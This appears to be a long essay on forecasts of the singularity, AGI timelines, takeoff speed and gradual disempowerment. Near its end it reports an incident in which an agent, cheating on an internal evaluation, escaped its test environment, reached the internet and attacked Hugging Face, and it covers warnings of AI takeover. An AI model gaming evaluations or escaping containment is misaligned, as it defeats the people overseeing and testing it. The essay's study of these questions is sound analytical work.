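AI could make the number of researchers grow with the economy again, with no need to wait for people to be born and educated. A company can spend its income on chips, run more AI researchers on them, and use their discoveries to earn more and build better chips. This could matter because, in Johansen and Sornette's theoretical work, population, capital and technology can accelerate towards a singularity together even when none of them would do so alone.

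Restoring the link would raise e above zero only if the growing number of researchers more than made up for ideas becoming harder to find. If the two effects cancelled out, growth would only be exponential and would not become infinite at any finite date.

Even a positive e would not restore the old dates, because the formula would need a new starting point and a new growth rate, and neither can be estimated from ancient population figures. The total computing power of new AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth were hyperbolic, the curve would become infinite in 11 years with e = 0.1 and in 109 years with e = 0.01. Shortages of chips and electricity would interrupt the growth first in either case, but the date depends heavily on e, and one or two years of faster AI research are far too few to measure e.

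### Does this support 2045?

| Source | Data | Date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | population | 2026 | population becomes infinite |
| Korotayev | Modis's milestones | 2029 | change stops accelerating |
| Roodman | world output | about 2047 (median) | output becomes infinite in half the model's runs |
| Johansen and Sornette | population and share prices | 2042–2062 | an abrupt change of regime |
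| Kurzweil | computing per dollar | 2045 | people merge with AI |

Two of these dates are close to Kurzweil's 2045, which he calculated without using population or world output. The agreement isn't impressive, because the dates are for different events, and Korotayev's means almost the opposite of Kurzweil's. The methods also aren't independent, because three of the four long-run results depend on population data, either directly or through estimates of ancient output, and the fourth uses a list that Kurzweil had also used.

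A date near the middle of this century is also less surprising than it looks. A hyperbola reaches infinity in 1/(e × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. If g is between 2% and 3% a year and e is between ½ and 1, that is 33 to 100 years. Anyone fitting such a curve around the year 2000 would have got a date between about 2033 and 2100, whatever was happening in computing. If the growth rate then stays constant instead of rising, the date moves one year later every year.

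The closeness of 2047 and 2052 to 2045 therefore supports Kurzweil's date only very weakly. The long-run curves do give some support to the broader claim that growth can accelerate for centuries when its products feed back into it. A curve fitted to the past can't settle whether AI has restarted that process, but growth rates will show it.

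## When do AI forecasters expect human-level AI and superintelligence?

Some of the best-known AI forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while the typical expert on a much larger panel doesn't expect human-level AI until 2050. Part of this gap arises because forecasters set different tests for human-level AI, which they usually call "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and some forecast narrower or stronger systems instead. Most give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

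### Early dates

I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, predicted its date several times, according to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. In 1962 he expected it in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his predicted date slipped by two years per year, as fast as predictions for fusion power slipped in its early decades.

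In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, correctly said it would take more than 50 years. In 1970, *Life* magazine published the most famous forecast of the period, quoting the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky said the journalist had made it up.

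Later forecasters based their dates on hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power by about 2010. Ten years later, he predicted that machines cheap enough for robots would do so in the 2020s. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which is close to what $1,000 bought in 2023 if the simple arithmetic of AI chips counts. His hardware date has held up better than Kurzweil's mainly because his estimate of the brain's processing power was a hundred times lower.

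In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window that has four years left. Its midpoint was then 24 years away, a very common distance for AI predictions.

### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 onwards. Armstrong, who later organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the experts' dates were common.

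Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, only a fifth would have fallen in that ten-year band. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important without much risk of the prediction failing during their career.

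Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence, and the predictions may not be fully independent of each other. In one collection of published AI forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Another popular theory is the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They rejected the theory because only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Their test doesn't rule out the looser claim that people expect to live to see AI. Even without a wish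 to escape death, anyone under fifty who habitually says "in twenty years" will usually be predicting AI within their own lifetime.

Kurzweil doesn't fit the twenty-year pattern. He predicted human-level AI 30 years ahead and the singularity 40 years ahead, and he has kept both dates since. A forecaster who always placed human-level AI twenty years ahead would have said 2019 in 1999 and 2046 now.

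Kurzweil fits the Maes–Garreau law better. He was born in 1948, and in 1999 an American man his age could expect to live to nearly 80, which for him meant until about 2027. He predicts human-level AI about two years later, in 2029, which is also his revised date for rapidly rising life expectancy. He will be 97 in 2045, so his date for the singularity falls almost two decades after his life expectancy. The match for 2029 may be a coincidence, since he had a curve to derive the date from. Armstrong and Sotala mention him as one of many forecasters who make intermediate predictions that others can check.

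### Surveys and crowds

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The wording moved the forecast by 69 years, so the researchers can't have had firm dates in mind. The survey also predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

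80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, also compared forecasts from five kinds of expert in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It found that all five had moved their dates earlier in recent years, but considered none of the forecasts especially reliable. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about 2031 by the end of 2024.

Since then, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI has moved later. It was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the future of AI. The date had moved back about two years in 21 months, so AGI stayed about six years away. This was before the November report that changed many other forecasts. The Metaculus test for AGI is also broader than most. It requires assembling a complicated model car as well as passing a two-hour Turing test,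 so a program that could do every office job would fail without robotic skills.

The most detailed recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

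The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), in about 2057. The question also includes any delay before the panel recognises AGI. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report on the results of an earlier question that asked panellists to predict their colleagues' views.

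These medians are 24 years ahead for the experts, 21 for the superforecasters, and 24 for the researchers of 2023. Many of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database are also between 20 and 25 years ahead. That doesn't make the medians wrong, and the researchers' date in 2022 was nearly forty years away. But it is a reason to suspect that forecasters who give a date in the late 2040s partly mean that the milestone isn't close but they may live to see it.

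The panel's forecasts may also be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

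Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts slightly raised their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts give level 10, the nearest thing on the scale to a singularity, an 11% chance by 2040. Superforecasters have changed their minds more, over a longer period. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. Their 2026 answers imply a 40% chance by 2047, though for a somewhat different test.

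### AI 2027 gets its grades

The forecast that attracted the most attention in 2025 was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The title misled many readers about what the authors expected. Their mode, the single most likely year, was 2027. Their medians were later, because the intelligence explosion could come many years after 2027 but hardly any earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and the other authors' medians as the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

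In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was moving at roughly 65% of the pace in the project's scenario. In August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged.

Dividing 1 by the pace gives the proportional lag k, the multiple of the predicted time. A pace of 65% gives a k of 1.54, and paces of 70–90% give a k between 1.43 and 1.11. All of these values are smaller than the k of 2 that fits many of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions.

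The project applies its pace to the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Those dates fit an original horizon of about 20 months from April 2025:

20 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 27 months, and 20 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 33 months.

The same method delays the scenario's superintelligence from December 2027 to about November 2028 if progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace, or May 2029 at 65%. A proportional lag adds little delay to such short predictions. A k of 1.33 adds seven months to a 20-month prediction, but it would add 13 years to Kurzweil's 40-year prediction.

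An average pace also hides large differences between measures. A critic on the AI blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI was giving developers only 17% of the speed-up the scenario had predicted, although AI companies' revenue was at 80% of its predicted level. The AI Futures Project in effect replied by revising its starting point. It now thinks AI was helping developers less in early 2025 than it had believed, which makes the measured pace since then look slower. It also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 partly wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects as described.

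### How the authors moved their own dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's April 2025 model had. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than from disappointing news. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the new date for superintelligence was 2034, but the dates later moved earlier again.

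| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland, co-author |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion, 2028 | superhuman coder, 2030 |
| December 2025 | automated coder, late 2029 | automated coder, early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder, mid-2028 | automated coder, mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | superhuman AI researcher, 2027 |

The milestones differ, but the last is the hardest to achieve of the three kinds of AI coder and researcher, so the final change is larger than it looks. In 2025 Lifland's date moved about two years later in eight months, which is faster than time passes, so at that rate the event would never arrive. A few months later his date moved more than a year earlier in a single update, so the eight-month trend was useless for predicting the next change.

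In April the group moved mainly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than it had estimated, every four months or so instead of five and a half. By August it preferred another method, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and he expected the automated coder at an uplift of 20. Getting from 1 to 19 takes

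log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months,

which gives spring 2028.

Nobody knows the present uplift well. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4. Starting from 1.04 would delay the automated coder by only about two years, to 2030, because it adds 4.6 doublings. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by nearly as much.

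Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave much the same date as the time horizon and a projection of AI companies' revenue. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, which makes the agreement less impressive. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

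### November 2026

The latest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project now thinks this acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo had given that outcome about a 4% chance. All the project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher that can take over AI research in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

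Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and on better methods for using it. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

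rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With computing power fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra puts the increase in labour needed at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, twelvefold. If each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

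Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain. If labour matters less than the computing power used for experiments, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by more than tenfold, but further gains in labour would also do less to speed up discovery.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in a lecture in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reported. In a podcast around the same time, according to Zvi, he said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause in development. These warnings don't give a median date for superintelligence, because a person can consider a 20% risk of losing control of the world high while still expecting it not to happen. But he could hardly give them if he thought AI that powerful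 was decades away.

These forecasts are not independent. Lifland named METR's report as the biggest influence on the project's new dates, and Cotra's calculation starts from the same report, which covers only one company. The forecasters also read one another's drafts, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. They are a close circle, much like the 1990s futurists who made many of the older predictions.

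The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Several of the forecasters are campaigning for such a slowdown, so they hope their dates will turn out too early.

### Doubts about 2027

Zvi is more cautious than others who take 2027 seriously. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than half, "but not so far under". Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

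Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a more basic objection, that forecasters extrapolate from tidy test tasks. He argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it handling much shorter tasks in messy real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic alone, so they could both be right about the companies they studied.

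Company leaders have often named the earliest dates. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning AI more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but called it less precise than it should be and unlikely to come true.

But the leaders' record is better than their critics assume. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. What the leaders promised in six months usually took six to eighteen, a k of between 1 and 3 in the terms used for Kurzweil. Todd's own forecast, published in March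 2025, was also too slow.

Some people refuse to give a date. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take between five and 500 years. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people can estimate how long a project will take if it needs only money and effort, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found when they wrote. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they give no date for superintelligence because they do not assume that this progress will lead to it.

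| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | November 2026 | superintelligence, by naive extrapolation | within a year |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | something close to a superhuman AI researcher | probably by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "high risk" by late 2029 |
| **Kurzweil** | 1999 | **human-level AI** | **2029** |
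| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 2033 |
| **Kurzweil** | 2005 | **singularity** | **2045** |
| Superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel | spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |

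### Is 2045 late or early?

If the singularity means superintelligence, 2045 is too late a date according to the AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence about 18 years earlier. Kurzweil himself expects it in the 2030s. The expert panel's forecasts suggest 2045 is too early, because they imply only about a 30% chance that even AGI will exist by then. That figure is interpolated between the panel's dates of 2039 and 2050 and allows for the chance of no AGI this century.

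The panel's forecast is older, and progress has already been faster than some of its shorter-range predictions. The 2027 forecasts are based on newer evidence, but most rely heavily on one report. A median in the early 2030s for superintelligence would give weight to both and still leave a substantial chance of arrival after 2045. A long international pause would raise that chance, and none of the 2027 forecasts allows for one.

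None of these forecasters gives a date for the merger between people and AI that Kurzweil now calls the singularity. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2027, the merger might not happen by 2045. If each generation of implants needs six years of testing in people, starting in 2027 instead of 2029 would only move the arrival of implants with ten million channels from about 2055 to 2053.

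## Could gradual progress lead to the same outcome without a sudden takeoff?

Several writers expect AI to change the world as much as a sudden takeoff would, but step by step, with people getting used to each step. They don't expect one memorable year, as forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2034 suggest. The same change could happen by 2045, but only if the world economy grew about three times as fast as China's did in its best decades. At China's pace, it would take until about 2075. The speed of change also matters because it affects how long people have to correct mistakes and how far ahead the leading company or country can get.

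### How sudden is sudden?

AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from having a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. But people haven't agreed on when a takeoff begins or ends, so two people could give different lengths for the same takeoff.

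In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than anything in modern history.

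Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a weaker version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, and that weaker AI would have nearly as large an effect. The economy would therefore be changing quickly before the most powerful systems existed. "Slow" in this sense means that AI has large effects sooner.

A sudden takeoff by this test may have happened before. AI Impacts applied the test to estimates of past output and placed the takeoff between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when people were taking up farming. The evidence is thin, since nobody knows output in those millennia to within a factor of two.

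The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that Christiano's test can also classify a takeoff as sudden when the technology behind it advances steadily. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and its output quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total output rises by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. AI's growth rate is constant throughout, but at the start of the fourth year total output was only 79% higher than four years earlier, so the test counts this takeoff as sudden.

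Gradual progress can also be fast. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson modelled a takeoff without jumps and predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which rises without jumps but is still very steep.

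### Kurzweil's curve is smooth as well

Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes–Garreau law, thinks any date for the singularity is an illusion. He made the case in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he posted on the blog The Technium in 2006 and reposted twenty years later. On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical at the end, wherever the graph ends. Extending the graph by another ten years makes the part that looked vertical look flat, and a new vertical part appears at the end.

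Kelly also argues that people can recognize a singularity only after they have passed through it. He considers language a singularity of sorts, but people acquired it continuously and could not have seen what was happening. He imagines a caveman at a campfire excitedly announcing that everyone is talking, and his friends asking what he means.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that exponential growth looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". His 2005 book, quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, also calls it "a future period" of very rapid change.

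But Kurzweil denied that this makes the date meaningless. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 80 million. On a logarithmic graph the two periods look identical, but the second changed far more people's lives.

Both men are partly right. Where the graph looks steep depends on the viewer's place in time, so steepness can't supply a date. A fixed level, such as AI that can do any job, doesn't depend on the viewer. Kurzweil's 2045 marks the point where a smooth curve reaches such a level, though the level he chose is arbitrary.

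### A hundredfold by three routes

Some people think suddenness is unimportant because large changes add up whether they arrive quickly or slowly. People get used to each change before the next one comes, so no single day stands out, but someone who slept through the whole period would wake in an unrecognisable world.

The table shows world output on three invented paths, starting from 1 in 2027. On one path, output grows 30% a year. On another, it grows 3% a year until 2039 and then doubles every year. On the last, it grows 10% a year, roughly China's rate for three decades.

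| Year | 30% a year | 3% a year, then yearly doubling from 2039 | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2035 | 8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2039 | 23 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2042 | 51 | 11 | 4.2 |
| 2045 | 112 | 91 | 5.6 |

The first two paths reach about a hundred times the starting level around 2045. Growth of 10% a year reaches that level after 48 years, in 2075. At today's 3%, it would take 156 years.

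By Christiano's test, the 30% path is a slow takeoff because output doubles every 2.6 years and never within a single year. The 10% path is not a takeoff, because output takes more than seven years to double, but it reaches the same level thirty years later.

Most people alive today have grandparents or great-grandparents who lived through a large change of this kind. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued in a magazine editorial that the singularity has already happened and that nobody noticed. His mother's generation was born into a world of firelight and horses and died in a world of electronics, where people could travel between any two cities in a long day. Bisson thinks progress has been slowing since.

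His example supports the idea that people adapt, but the people in it had a lifetime to do so. At 3% a year, output rises about tenfold in 78 years, while on the 30% path it does so in less than nine. A child born in 2027 would see more growth before leaving school than Bisson's mother saw in her life, and nobody knows whether people can adapt to change that fast.

Gradual growth could also match the output of a sudden takeoff without producing the same kind of world. A society could become a hundred times richer without connecting anyone's brain to a computer, or it could build superintelligence while most of the economy still ran as before. The argument that gradual progress leads to the same outcome is more convincing for wealth, which accumulates by its nature, than for a merger with machines, which people have to choose.

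### Altman's gentle version

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the best-known person to hold that the singularity has started and feels ordinary. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that it was so far much less weird than it should be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his mechanism as several feedback loops running together, in which AI improves research, the research produces better AI and robots, and the robots build infrastructure for still more powerful AI.

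Altman does not expect daily life to become unrecognisable. Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?*, which mocks his essay, quotes his prediction that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. That is probably true, but it is an odd prediction to make if we are already past an event horizon in Vinge's sense of a limit to prediction. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes Altman to be using the term for the point where AI begins to improve itself.

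In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects the remark with an incident the week before. An agent running on two OpenAI models, trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that escaping was only part of what a singularity would involve. The agent had not set its own goals or sustained itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

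Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual change with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, but Kurzweil had dropped the idea of such a break by 2006. The two men disagree mainly about what level of AI to use as the marker. Altman says the process began at a level AI has already passed, while Kurzweil's date is for a much higher level.

Altman's claim is hard to test, because if a singularity can be under way while life looks normal, then normal life is no evidence against it. World output is one check, since feedback loops as strong as the ones he describes should eventually push its growth far above 3% a year. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objects to the idea that the singularity will be gentle. He thinks Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

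### Slow change that ends badly

Gradual progress can also lead to the outcome people fear from a sudden takeoff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing power.

People influence governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work they depend on. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them content, and a company that needs staff has to pay them. As AI takes over those roles, governments and companies stop needing people, and votes and purchases lose influence too. People may also lose influence over culture if AI produces most of what they read and watch. The state could eventually run very efficiently while citizens have no real part in governing it.

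The changes reinforce one another because economic power shapes politics and culture. Each change can look sensible when somebody makes it. For example, a company that lets AI make decisions may beat a rival that waits for its managers to decide. No one has to intend the final result. The loss of control would also be hard to date, because people's last chance to regain it might pass years before anyone tried.

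In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance and include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also produce feedback in the other direction, when people organise against a change, governments restrict it, or different countries take different routes. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

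Jedlička proposes that a social break, which he calls a "social singularity", could come before any technological one. The expectation of superintelligence could set off conflict or panic while the machines were still improving smoothly, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fisher and Severini describe a different effect of expectation, in which the belief that AI will transform the world pressures companies and states to build it first.

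In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower progress, which gives Jedlička some support. But he doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be. To prevent disempowerment, it would have to succeed while governments and companies still needed the people who were resisting.

### Powerful AI in a slow world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, but with a less radical result. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in this sense can transform an economy, but the change takes decades and people stay in control.

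Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that other writers treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and businesses start using them, and industries then reorganise around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in AI need not have sudden effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They reject a fast takeoff and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

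They do not say that progress will then stop. They write that somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. So they disagree with Kurzweil more about the coming decades than about where technology finally leads.

By November 2026 the emphasis had changed a little. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers by leading AI agents. The three researchers still expect people and organisations to set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Unlike many who make this point, they go on to ask whether regulators could redesign trials to be quicker.

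Software is the best place to look for such limits, because programmers started using AI early and record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

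| Stage of work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They also found that new apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

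Their explanation is that a chain of work is limited by its slowest links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. An example shows how severe this is. If code and human review count equally at some stage and start at 1, output is

Y = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−⅓).

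With 2.8 times the code and no more review, Y rises to 1.24. With infinite code it rises only to 1.26.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because the limit exists only while people do the reviewing. If AI could also check and release software, the limit would move to the next stage that needs people, or disappear. Demirer and colleagues also could not measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

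AI might also advance faster than other fields because of how its researchers work. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) credits the speed of AI research to habits that any field could adopt. Researchers share data and ready-to-run code, and compete on public tests with a common score. One team can repeat another's experiment within minutes and start improving on it. Fields without these habits advance more slowly, so the result is uneven progress rather than a singularity. This explanation fits the 2010s better than 2026, when some of the fastest progress takes place inside companies that publish little about it.

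### When smooth progress turns into an explosion

Good and Yudkowsky would reply that all this describes AI as a tool for people. Once AI can do the research that improves AI, that research no longer needs the slow human stages, even if they remain everywhere else.

A simple model assumes that the supply of chips is fixed and that AI does all the research on its own software. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research. How the pace of progress changes depends on one number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

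| r | Length of successive doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years, 8 years … |
| 1 | 1 year every time |
| 2 | 1 year, 8½ months, 6 months … with no limit to the number of doublings in 3.4 years |

Progress is continuous in all of these cases, but it keeps slowing if r is below 1 and becomes an intelligence explosion if r is above 1. The AI Futures Project has modeled the same feedback in much more detail.

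For computer chips, r is about 5. Bloom's team found that 21 doublings of chip density took an 18-fold increase in researchers, which is just over four doublings. If software were similar and needed only researchers, its progress would explode. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's formula, r has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for that to happen. If they are as hard to substitute for each other as code and human review, a fixed supply of chips eventually slows progress however large r is.

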